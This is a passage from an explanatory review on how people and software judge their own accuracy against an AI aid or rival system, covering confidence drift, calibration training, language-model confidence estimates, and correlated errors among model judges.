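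*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of how AI affects self-assessment, treats such results as evidence of a robust mechanism, which goes too far. Everyone in the experiment used an AI with the same average confidence, and no group judged all 120 cases without one. Most participants started below 80%, so if people simply grow surer with practice, their ratings would have approached the AI's anyway. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident. But people who give unusually high ratings once tend to give more ordinary ones later, even without any influence. The comparison with feedback is inconclusive too, since feedback would have shown participants that they were right much less than 80% of the time. A better test would assign some people to an AI that displays 60% confidence and others to one that displays 90%.

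If the drift is real, it would particularly harm a user trying to judge whether the aid is better than she is. In the group that received advice, participants' first answers matched the AI's on at least 69% of cases. Independent errors would have produced only about 58% agreement, so participants and the AI seem to have made some of the same mistakes. A participant who had come to think she was right 80% of the time, and who assumed independent errors, would estimate the AI's accuracy at about 82%. This estimate is nearly correct, but only because her overestimate of her own accuracy offsets her mistaken assumption of independence. She would conclude that she and the AI were about equally accurate, when the AI was 16 percentage points better.

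Other experiments found no lasting effect. The event planners who had received advice were no more confident before their last event, which everyone planned alone, than those who had received none. The advised planners had seen only two AI plans, and neither included a confidence figure they could imitate. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no evidence that an AI that sometimes withheld its advice changed people's confidence in their own later answers, though this result concerns withholding advice, not advice in general.

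### How trust can rise in a circle

If an aid changes its user's answers as well as her confidence, she may come to trust it because it agrees with answers it influenced. This could happen to a radiologist who never learns the diagnoses and judges software by averaged credits.

1. She is 55% sure that a certain kind of shadow is a tumour. The software marks the image as clear and earns a credit of only 0.45, because it disagrees with her.
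2. She accepts its answer and also takes it as a lesson about such shadows.
3. When a similar image arrives, she says "clear" herself, with 65% confidence. The software says the same and earns 0.65.
4. The agreement makes her surer. On the next such image she is 80% sure, and the software earns 0.80.
5. Because she now trusts the software more, she accepts its answers more readily on other kinds of image, and the same thing happens there.

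Her trust has risen although she has received no evidence about any diagnosis. If the software misreads these shadows, she has also learned to make the same mistake. The likelihood rule does not prevent this, because it assumes that her answers and the software's are independent among cases in which she is equally confident. Under that rule, each time the software agrees with an answer she is 80% confident in, the odds that it is 80% rather than 60% accurate rise by about a fifth. In the scratch-card experiment described earlier, confidence also rose without new evidence, but it could only reinforce people's own opinions, not those of an aid as it does here.

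The circle favours the aid only if the user adopts its answers. Suppose instead that her confidence in each answer rises from 70% to 80%, but she changes none of them and still agrees with the aid on 62% of cases. The aid's average credit rises from 0.55 to 0.57, much less than her self-confidence. Under the agreement formula, her estimate of the aid falls from 80% to 70%. In both calculations, she becomes less likely to prefer the aid's judgment to her own.

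Recording an answer and a confidence rating before seeing advice prevents the aid from influencing the rating on that case. When Li and colleagues' AI acted as an advisor, people's confidence differed from the AI's by an average of 7.9 points in their first answers and 3.0 points in their final answers. But the radiologist in the example also gave her answer first every time, and by the third step that answer came from the software, even though she recorded it before seeing the software's output.

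No experiment described here followed people through the whole circle, and the evidence for its separate steps is mixed. Li and colleagues' participants were no more accurate in the last stage than in the first. They probably would have been if they had absorbed many answers from an AI that was much better than they were, so the answers apparently did not carry over, though their confidence may have. The event planners rated the AI more highly after reading its plans, but the difference was gone by the last event. The circle should be strongest in work where similar cases recur, and neither experiment was designed to include such repetition.

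### Calibrating people before they use an aid

Errors in self-confidence matter because people seem to give it a lot of weight when deciding whether to accept an aid's answer. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at the lowest of five levels, and still did so 35.9% of the time when it was at the highest. Each extra point of confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, after the researchers controlled for whether the student and the AI were right. The exact figures are uncertain, since 81.8% could mean as few as 9 cases out of 11, and the researchers chose this analysis after collecting the data. The reported percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the disagreements, so keeping a confident answer was a good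 policy only for students who tended to be right when they were confident.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to make people's self-confidence match their accuracy more closely. They first compared three methods on the same income task, without any AI, with 241 people. One group had to consider, before rating their confidence, which facts favoured the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer. A third group first practised on 20 cases, where they saw the right answers, learned whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then received a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group did none of this.

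The researchers measured calibration error by sorting answers into bands of confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. Considering the opposite and practising with answers both reduced this error compared with the control group, but betting did not. Considering the opposite is more relevant to users without feedback because it needs no right answers, but people found it more demanding. The control group's confidence was the least accurate, yet they rated it as more appropriate than either successful group rated theirs. Users may therefore not notice when their confidence needs calibrating.

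In a further experiment with 117 people, Ma and colleagues gave 57 of them the practice session. Everyone then judged 20 new cases with an AI that displayed its confidence and was right on 15. People who had practised were better calibrated and more accurate, both before and after seeing the AI's advice. They ended up wrong less often when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. When they had first disagreed with the AI, their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who had not practised.

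That last result is the best evidence on whether calibration helped people choose between their own answers and the AI's, and it is not encouraging. The other improvements could have come from practice at the task. People who had seen 20 extra cases with answers got 78% of their first answers right, more than people who had not, so they needed the AI to correct them less often.

When people disagreed with the AI, the practice made them more likely to follow whichever of the two was surer. This reduced errors when the AI was sure and right or unsure and wrong, but increased them when it was sure and wrong or unsure and right. Cases of the second kind are common even with a well calibrated AI. This AI was right on six of the ten cases where it was least sure, and its confidence was misleading on seven of the 20 cases overall. A person who always followed the surer party would therefore sometimes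 reject good advice because the AI was less sure.

### A tutorial that improved self-assessment but not reliance

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used a shorter lesson. Their 249 participants answered two sets of six four-option logic questions. For each question, they chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their six final answers were right. Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions, and half saw the right answers, with an explanation for each question they had got wrong.

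Among the 87 people who took this tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average error in the estimate fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their use of the AI did not change significantly. The table shows the results for those who underestimated their first score and those who overestimated it.

| First estimate | Final answers right, before and after | Switched to the AI after disagreeing, before and after |
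|---|---|---|
| Too low | 73%, 55% | 47%, 48% |
| Too high | 46%, 51% | 31%, 36% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overestimated themselves and harmed those who had underestimated themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is luck, which strongly affects a score on six questions. People who scored unusually well were more likely to have guessed their score too low. On the next six questions, their scores would tend to fall and the overestimators' scores would tend to rise, with or without a tutorial. Both groups did end up close to the overall average of 57%. Chance could also explain part of the improvement in self-assessment, since the researchers selected these people for having misjudged themselves once. When the researchers compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant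 effect on later accuracy or reliance. Kuiper (2022), in *Knowing Better Than the AI*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, also concludes that the tutorial improved self-assessment but failed to promote appropriate reliance.

The experiment is often relevant to discussions of overconfidence because people who overestimated their scores also relied less on the AI. That link is partly a result of how overestimation was measured. Someone who rejects correct advice gets fewer final answers right, so any given estimate of her score is more likely to be too high.

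The tutorial was also poorly suited to teaching people when to rely on the AI. Participants estimated how well they had done with the AI's help, so improving those estimates did not show them how accurate they were alone. The AI was right on only two of the four tutorial questions but on two thirds of the others, so anyone who judged it by the tutorial would have underestimated it.

### What a few known answers would add

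A few cases with known answers can reveal serious overconfidence, which a user cannot detect from her agreement with the aid alone if it inflates all her ratings equally. Suppose she says she is 95% sure of each of ten answers but has only a 70% chance of being right on each. She then has a 62% chance of getting at least three wrong, compared with about 1% if her ratings were accurate. She could therefore often learn from ten known answers that her most confident ratings, on which the likelihood rule depends most, are unreliable.

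They are much less useful for measuring how accurate she is. If she is right 70% of the time, an estimate from four cases, as in He and colleagues' tutorial, has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Ma and colleagues' 20 cases would reduce it to 10 points. When the aid is 80% accurate, that is still far too imprecise for the agreement formula. She would rank herself above the aid if she overestimated her accuracy by less than five points.

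A user who knows the correct answers to 20 cases would do better to score both herself and the aid on them than to score only herself and infer the aid's accuracy from how often the two agree. Comparing the two scores gives the difference between her accuracy and the aid's with a standard error of about 14 points. With the aid's accuracy inferred from agreement, the standard error would be about 26 points, even if she knew the agreement rate exactly.

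She can save more effort by looking up answers only where she and the aid disagree. With two possible answers, exactly one of them is right each time they disagree. In this example they would disagree 20 times in about 53 cases. If she checked those 20, the aid would come out ahead 84% of the time, she would come out ahead 8% of the time, and the rest would be ties. This shows who is better overall, but it would not reveal mistakes they share, so she would also need to check some cases where they agree, especially the confident ones.

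The timing of the checks matters if confidence drifts during use. Ma and colleagues gave people the right answers only before they worked with the AI, while Li and colleagues gave the answers either after every case or never. A middle option would be to spread a small number of cases with known answers through ordinary work, which could catch an error in confidence that developed after the training. These cases would have to resemble the rest of the work. A radiologist who checked herself only against patients who went on to have surgery would learn little about the tumours that she and the software had both missed.

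## Software agents that use their own confidence to judge another system

Like the radiologist, a program that judges another system without feedback needs a confidence rating for its own answers that the other system has not influenced. A program can get one more easily than a person can, because it can answer a case in one run and compare answers in another. Its later answers also won't drift towards the other system's unless someone retrains it. The quality of the rating depends partly on how the program produces it.

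### How a program obtains confidence

An image classifier calculates a probability for each possible label and chooses the label with the highest probability, which is its confidence. Language models write text, so getting a confidence from them takes an extra step. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that estimate confidence from the model's word probabilities, its consistency over repeated answers, its internal signals, or a figure it states when asked.

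A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as its confidence in option B. Free text is harder, because the model has to divide its probability among many phrasings of the same answer, as Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, explain. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and calculate

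P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")).

If the two words have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 75%. When a model answers the same question repeatedly, its confidence is the share of answers that agree, so a model that gives the same answer in 40 of 50 attempts has a confidence of 80%.

Test results differ on which method best separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared methods on eleven models that sorted texts into categories. Scoring the category labels by their token probabilities gave areas of 0.74 to 0.77, while the models' stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers gave only 0.57 to 0.66. On 100 trivia questions, however,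 *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found areas of 0.96 and 0.94 for two models' stated confidence, and about 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among repeated answers. Those results rest on only 17 wrong answers. A model's confidence may also be a better indicator that it lacks a fact than that it has put a text in the wrong category.

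An agent's stated confidence depends on how the request is worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 80% confidence.

### How far confidence exceeds accuracy

Agreement among repeated answers can greatly overstate accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a test in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answered graduate-level questions with four options, 50 times each. On average, 89% of its answers to a question agreed, but the most common answer was right on only 48% of questions. A program that took the 89% as its self-trust would overestimate its accuracy by 41 percentage points. Using only the questions where at least 80% of the attempts agreed would have helped little, because the most common answer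 was still wrong on 48% of them. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent (82%) and slightly more accurate (52%).

The confidence a model states can be less accurate than the confidence implied by its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than the confidence implied by their token probabilities. These are weak models, and leading models would do much better on such questions.

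In an exploratory check of three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding found similar overconfidence in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three. Ding also found signs that Claude and GPT models share some of their confident mistakes. These mistakes are especially harmful when a program judges another system by how often the two agree, because each one counts against any system that gets the case right. If the program declined to answer, the case would be left out of the comparison.

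### Machine self-confidence in five parts

Robots and vehicles make long sequences of decisions, and a single probability of being right is little help in predicting how such a sequence will go. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use the term machine self-confidence for an agent's assessment of its own ability to carry out a task. This is closer to self-trust than to confidence in one answer. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, divides the assessment into five factors.

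One example is a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts before a motorcycle gang catches it. A human supervisor can cancel the trip before it starts.

| Factor | General question | Question for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the agent understood the task? | Do its goals match the supervisor's priorities? |
| Model and data validity | Does its model of the world fit reality? | Does the gang move as the model predicts? |
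| Solver quality | Is its planning method good enough? | Does it look far enough ahead on this map? |
| Outcome assessment | Are the expected results acceptable? | How often, and how badly, will it fall short? |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone? | How did earlier deliveries go? |

The outcome assessment works as follows. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and it gains 1,000 on arrival. The supervisor sets a standard, such as breaking even at zero points. The program simulates the trip thousands of times and calculates two averages over all the runs: how far the results exceed the standard, counting failures as zero, and how far they fall short of it, counting successes as zero. The score is

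(average excess − average shortfall) / (average excess + average shortfall),

which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose the truck arrives with 600 points in 60% of the runs, and the gang catches it in the other 40%, leaving it with −1,200. Averaged over all runs, the excess is 360 and the shortfall is 480, so the score is −120/840, or −0.14. The truck will probably succeed, but its losses when caught are large enough to put its average result below the standard. A score that counted only successes and failures would be +0.20.

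Separating the factors also helps explain a low score. Israelsen and colleagues measure solver quality by comparing the truck's simulated results with those of a slower, trusted planner. A score of 1 means the two do equally well, and 0 means the truck's planner does much worse. A planner that looked ten steps ahead scored 1.01 on a map with 13 intersections, but 0.43 on a map with 45. In another example, the outcome score fell to −1 on a fairly easy map only because the planner had not finished its calculations. The supervisor should cancel a trip if the map is too dangerous, but if the plan is unfinished, more computing time may be enough.

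Israelsen and colleagues worked out how to calculate solver quality and outcome assessment, but only sketched possible methods for the other three factors. In a study with 255 human supervisors, those who saw reports on both solver quality and outcome assessment completed more deliveries than the others, but their trust in the truck rose only slightly.

An agent could use the framework to estimate its side of a comparison with another system. However, it could not put the scores into the agreement formula, because a score of 0.67 does not mean a 67% chance of success. Two agents could instead compare their outcome scores on the same task, though the one with the more optimistic model of the world would have an unfair advantage. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that the data behind the scores come largely from the agent's own version of the task. They recommend checking the agent's predictions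 against what happened, which requires feedback.

### Estimating accuracy from average confidence

Averaging a classifier's confidence over a set of new cases can give an estimate of its self-trust, as it can for a person. But this confidence is often poorly calibrated when the new cases differ from those used in training. In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested several corrections that use older cases with known answers.

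One correction is to subtract the drop in average confidence from the old accuracy. If a classifier was right on 90% of the old cases with an average confidence of 95%, and its average confidence on the new cases is 85%, its estimated accuracy on the new cases is 80%. Another correction is to find the confidence threshold that 90% of the old cases exceeded, matching the old accuracy, and use the share of new cases that exceed it as the estimate.

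Deng and colleagues first followed single classifiers across many sets of distorted or unfamiliar images. Average confidence explained a mean of 86% of the variance in accuracy, and the threshold method 89%. The results varied greatly between classifiers, and average confidence explained only 53% for one bird classifier. A high percentage means that confidence falls when accuracy falls, but the two can still differ. For example, confidence might fall from 95% to 85% while accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Estimating accuracy from confidence would then require several test sets with known answers.

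They also asked whether confidence could rank many classifiers on the same unlabelled images, which is closer to choosing between a program and its rival. The table gives the rank correlation with true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

| Images | Average confidence | Threshold method | Fall in confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (ImageNet) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
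| Small pictures (CIFAR-10) | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Tumour slides (Camelyon17) | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.77 |

On the tumour slides, confidence was almost useless for finding the best of 45 classifiers, and the corrections based on old cases did not help. The nuclear norm did much better. It is high when a classifier gives each answer with high confidence and uses all the labels, so it penalizes one that confidently labels nearly every slide clear. Labelling nearly every slide clear would be a fault in a set with many tumours but is normal in screening, where tumours are rare. In a separate test on everyday objects, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest label had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one.

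Language models show a similar split. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o on unlabelled cases correlated strongly with its performance across prediction tasks. Three weaker models' estimates of their own performance had little correlation with their actual performance, so those estimates gave little warning of poor results.

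A second model can also learn to predict the first one's errors. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used this method to rank a classifier's accuracy on tweets from 15 cities and on reviews of 15 kinds of product. Language models that predicted errors gave better rankings than average confidence. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy differed widely between cities or products, and when the predicted errors matched the classifier's actual errors.

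### A language model as the judge

Developers now often use one language model to grade another. Without an answer key, the judge can only compare each answer with its own. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the simplest version of this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key, so a model's grade was how often it agreed with the judge.

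This grade differs from the model's true accuracy for two reasons. The judge wrongly gives credit when both choose the same wrong answer, and wrongly withholds it when the model is right and the judge is not. So

grade − true accuracy = share of cases with the same wrong answer − share where only the model is right.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and grades other models by how many of their answers match its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80, and chooses the same wrong option as the judge on 12 of the 20 questions the judge misses. Its grade is 72. A stronger model gets 95 right, including all of the judge's 80, and repeats the judge's wrong answer on three of the five it misses. Its grade is 83. A flawless model would get only 80, less than the stronger model, because it shares none of the judge's mistakes. Grading this way repeats the error people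 made when they preferred advisors who shared their mistakes.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Judges graded weaker models too high, especially models from the judge's own company, and graded stronger models too low. These judges counted agreement regardless of their confidence. A judge that gave less weight to answers it was unsure of could avoid some of these grading errors, but it would still miss mistakes that it shared with the other model and was confident about.

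The problem is greatest when a model grades its own work. If it judges its answers using the same beliefs that produced them, it will find no mistakes, and the formula will give it a grade of 100% whatever its accuracy. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery and colleagues on language models' preference for their own output. A bias toward their own style could also contribute to this preference.

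### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of four-option questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a harder set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Chance is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even models with nothing in common. Whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge without an answer key can mistake a shared wrong answer for a correct one.

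Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. Coming from the same company was associated with 2 more points of agreement on wrong answers in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better judges will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will match the mistakes of the systems they grade.

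Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. They use each model's error rate and the correlation between the two models' errors to calculate how often both accept a false claim. The correlation adds the same kind of covariance term as in the agreement rate. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average within model families under one method, both will accept 4.2%, and with 0.26, the average across families, both will accept 3.3%. In their data, pairing models from different families did not reliably reduce shared mistakes, because individual accuracy varied so much between pairs. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8% within families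 by one method and 8.4% by another.

Some errors that two models share can be proved to exist without knowing any answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share a mistake, because one of the claims must be false. In the worst reported case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this check could show that at least 11% were false without an answer key. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if they confidently shared a misconception.

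Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. Three independent raters are enough to estimate everyone's accuracy in theory, but Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families and found far less independence than that. The judges decided how one sentence related to another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is

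*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, it is 2.2. No number of similar judges would raise it above 2.6.

On this first set of sentences, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which estimates each judge's accuracy from how the judges agree with one another, barely helped. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models. The majority vote got 84.3% of legal questions right and the best model 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

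These comparisons are a little unfair to the panels, because nobody can pick the best judge without knowing some of the answers. Agreement among judges is still informative. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, much more often than the panel was overall. But nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong, so a program that assumed independence would assign far too much confidence to a unanimous verdict.

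### Correcting confidence with stored cases

Software has a clear advantage over people because its developers can test it on many cases with known answers, measure how its confidence differs from its accuracy, and correct its confidence in every later case. The simplest correction replaces each level of confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. If answers given at 95% confidence were right 75% of the time, the program treats 95% as 75%. This would make even ratings like radiologist B's useful, because B was always wrong when 99% confident.

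A correction called temperature scaling adjusts all levels together with a single number, *T*, which developers choose to fit the stored cases. For two possible answers, it amounts to

new odds = (old odds)^(1/*T*).

With *T* = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, and 60% becomes 55%. Temperature scaling keeps the ratings in the same order, so it improves calibration but not sensitivity, which is why it could not help radiologist B.

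More extensive training can improve sensitivity too. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that training a language model on about 1,000 graded answers was enough for it to estimate its confidence better than standard methods without such training. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate classifier on a model's graded answers, which gives calibrated estimates without access to the model's internal workings. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement among repeated answers as the training target when the correct answers are unknown. That agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of models and test sets, but it can't correct mistakes that a model makes every time, including many of GPT-4.1's.

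A program can compare itself with another system much more precisely when it has more stored cases. With 20 known answers, a person's estimate of her own accuracy had a standard error of 10 points. With 1,000, the standard error for a program that is right 70% of the time is about 1.4 points, which is small enough for the program to compare itself with a system that is right 80% of the time.

Good calibration does not remove shared errors, but stored cases can help with these as well if the other system also answers them. Kim and colleagues advise measuring the error separately for each pair of judge and model. Let *h* be the share of the other system's right answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts a share *A* of the system's answers to new cases, the system's accuracy on them is

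*b* = (*A* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with the judge as the imperfect test. Suppose the judge accepted 85% of the right answers and, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the system, 40% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 76% of the new answers, the system's accuracy is (0.76 − 0.40)/(0.85 − 0.40), or 80%. A judge that used its own accuracy of 85% but assumed independent errors would have set *f*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, to 15% and estimated 87%.

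The correction requires *h* and *f* to stay the same on the new cases, although it does not require independent errors. On the tumour slides, corrections based on old cases ranked classifiers no better than uncorrected confidence did. The two shares can also change whenever a developer updates either system, and the judge's confidence and agreement rate might not reveal the change. To keep using the correction, a developer therefore has to keep collecting some new cases with known answers.
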